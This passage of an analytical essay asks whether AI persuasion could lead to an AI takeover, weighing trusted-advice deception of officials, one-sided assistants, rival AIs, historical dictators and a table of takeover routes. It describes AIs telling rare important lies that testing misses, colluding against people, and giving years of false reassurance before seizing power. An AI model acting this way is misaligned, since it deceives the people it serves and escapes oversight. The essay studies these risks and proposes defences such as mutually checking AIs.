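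The risk of discovery also grows with scale. If people catch 2 percent of an AI's important lies, an AI that tells one lie to each of three officials has about a 6 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.98^3). If it tells one to each of 1,000 officials, they will catch about 20 lies on average. Trusted advice therefore works better for deceiving a few people about something that matters than for misleading a whole government. A company that tests its AI on thousands of ordinary questions could easily miss such rare lies.

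Persuasion tools could also make an AI takeover easier without a deliberate plot and without giving anyone power directly. Some writers on AI risk expect these tools to improve only gradually, and defences to improve with them. Even so, parties and movements could use the tools to make their members more loyal and less willing to listen to outsiders. If that made a society worse at noticing its problems and agreeing on solutions, the society would also be worse at dealing with dangerous AI.

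The experiments described so far don't measure influence through trusted advice. Their persuaders were strangers who argued openly for a position, and listeners had no past advice from them to judge by. An experiment could measure this influence better by giving people a helpful assistant for several months and then having it recommend something harmless but wrong. Participants would have to consent to some deception, and the experiment would still test only small decisions.

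### When nobody argues back

An AI might also gain influence if it were the only persuader, or if most of the assistants people use argued for the same side. Every copy of a model could work toward the same goal, whereas a party's volunteers argue with one another and sometimes quit.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how a model influenced people when it discussed a political topic naturally and when it was instructed to argue for one side. The instructions added 10.6 percentage points to the model's effect on the views people expressed. They also multiplied the odds that people took the side the model favoured by 3.36 (95 percent confidence interval 2.46 to 4.61), where the odds are the chance of taking that side divided by the chance of not taking it. A company that measured its assistant's influence in ordinary conversation could therefore greatly underestimate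 how much the same assistant would influence people if it tried to persuade them.

Models with conservative instructions moved people to the right, and models with liberal instructions moved them to the left. This supports the sceptic's expectation that rivals with their own AIs would cancel much of the effect, as rival advertisements do. If 60 percent of people had an assistant that argued for a position and 20 percent had one that argued against it, the net shift would be roughly 10.6 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 4.2 points.

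A commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* expects AI to spread power more evenly because more people could compete for it. Another replies that the few owners of the most expensive machines could use them to concentrate power. The outcome probably depends on how similar the leading models are. If one company were a year ahead, its rivals would have only weaker persuaders. But larger models have so far been only modestly more persuasive, which suggests that those rivals could still undo much of its influence.

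Rival AIs can correct a falsehood only if they know about it. The essay on misaligned AIs points out that a second AI would also have to want to expose the first and be in a position to do so. AIs with different goals might still find it useful to cooperate against people. Even if the AIs disagreed openly, a busy official could dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary error or side with the AI that had been more useful. Officials who distrusted all their AIs might lose out to rivals who worked faster by trusting theirs.

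The essay therefore recommends setting up AIs with conflicting goals to check one another and report lies to people. It also recommends that governments avoid large shared memories, through which copies of one AI could coordinate. Neither measure would be a complete defence, but the experiments on conspiracy theories give the first some support, because a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims more than reversed the effect of the original one.

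If adults proved too hard to persuade, an AI could turn to children. Religions have always done this, as *slightly super persuasion will do* notes, and the results from Nazi schools suggest that it can work when the state controls every lesson. But it is very slow. A seven-year-old can't vote for another eleven years, and parents and teachers would have all that time to notice what an AI tutor was teaching.

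### Is there an efficient market for power?

The sceptic can answer all these routes with the "efficient market for power", an idea the friend in *slightly super persuasion will do* believes in. Traders leave no easy profits in an efficient financial market, and ambitious rivals should likewise have taken or blocked any easy path to power. People also learn to recognize new tricks, and a persuader that succeeds conspicuously gives others a reason to unite against it.

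Repeated victories can unite others against the winner. Napoleon's led the other European powers to form one coalition after another until they defeated him. The same could happen on a smaller scale to a company that suddenly won every political argument, because rivals, journalists and regulators would all want to know how it was doing so.

Even if competition for power works like an efficient market, someone with a real advantage can profit from it until others copy it. An AI that can talk privately with a billion people has an advantage no politician has had, so past competition doesn't show that persuasion couldn't win it power. Markets also work by correcting mistakes afterwards. Voters can remove a demagogue that way, but a takeover is by definition irreversible, so people would have to resist before it succeeded.

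Believers in the danger also reply that dictators have won power in this market. Some sceptics answer that even Hitler and Lenin had to work within limits set by other people. *slightly super persuasion will do* counters that Stalin had enough power to build the atomic bomb. An AI that planned to do without humans would need a ruler who could order the building of factories and power stations, as twentieth-century dictators could. AI surveillance would make it easier for such a ruler to check that officials obeyed.

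The post also rejects the idea that dictators were merely lucky. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and such open ambition is rare. This is fair evidence that ambition and planning help, but it doesn't show how often they are enough, and the post accepts that most people with such ambitions fail.

Lenin's case supports part of the reply. His Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 but won only about a quarter of the vote in the national election that followed. When the new assembly met in January, they shut it down. They didn't need to convert most Russians, but they did need armed men in the capital, an army that was falling apart, and then victory in a civil war. Persuasion helped them recruit soldiers and workers, but organization and force let a minority rule over everyone else.

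No dictator has controlled the whole world. An AI that ruled one country through a human ally would still face other governments with their own weapons and AIs, and would still need people to run its power stations. A commenter on the post asks what an AI would do with its power if it was brilliant at persuasion but couldn't run a civilization without humans. Another answers that it would convince everyone that AI is safe, speed up the building of robots to replace people, and only then take over. That plan relies on years of false reassurance rather than mass conversion, and the AI would have to keep it up while many people were looking for signs of danger.

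The table compares the routes. "Measured effects" means the results of the experiments and natural experiments on persuasion.

| Route | How many people must the AI move? | How far? | For how long? | Do the measured effects apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close election | Tens of thousands, in the right places | From one candidate to another | Until they vote, then again at each election | Yes, and they are large enough if the race is close |
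| Party leaders | A few leaders, who then move millions of followers | Leaders to a new policy, followers by about 15 points | Until the policy is in force | To the followers, but hardly to the leaders |
| Executives and officials | One to a few dozen | Far enough to break a rule or give up control | Until the decision is hard to undo | Barely, since the nearest tests used human lobbyists and minor officials |
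| Trusted advice | A few people who already rely on the AI | To accept one false claim among many true ones | Until they act on it | No |
| Persuasion without opposition | Millions | A modest shift, repeated many times | Years | Partly, from studies of broadcasting and schools |
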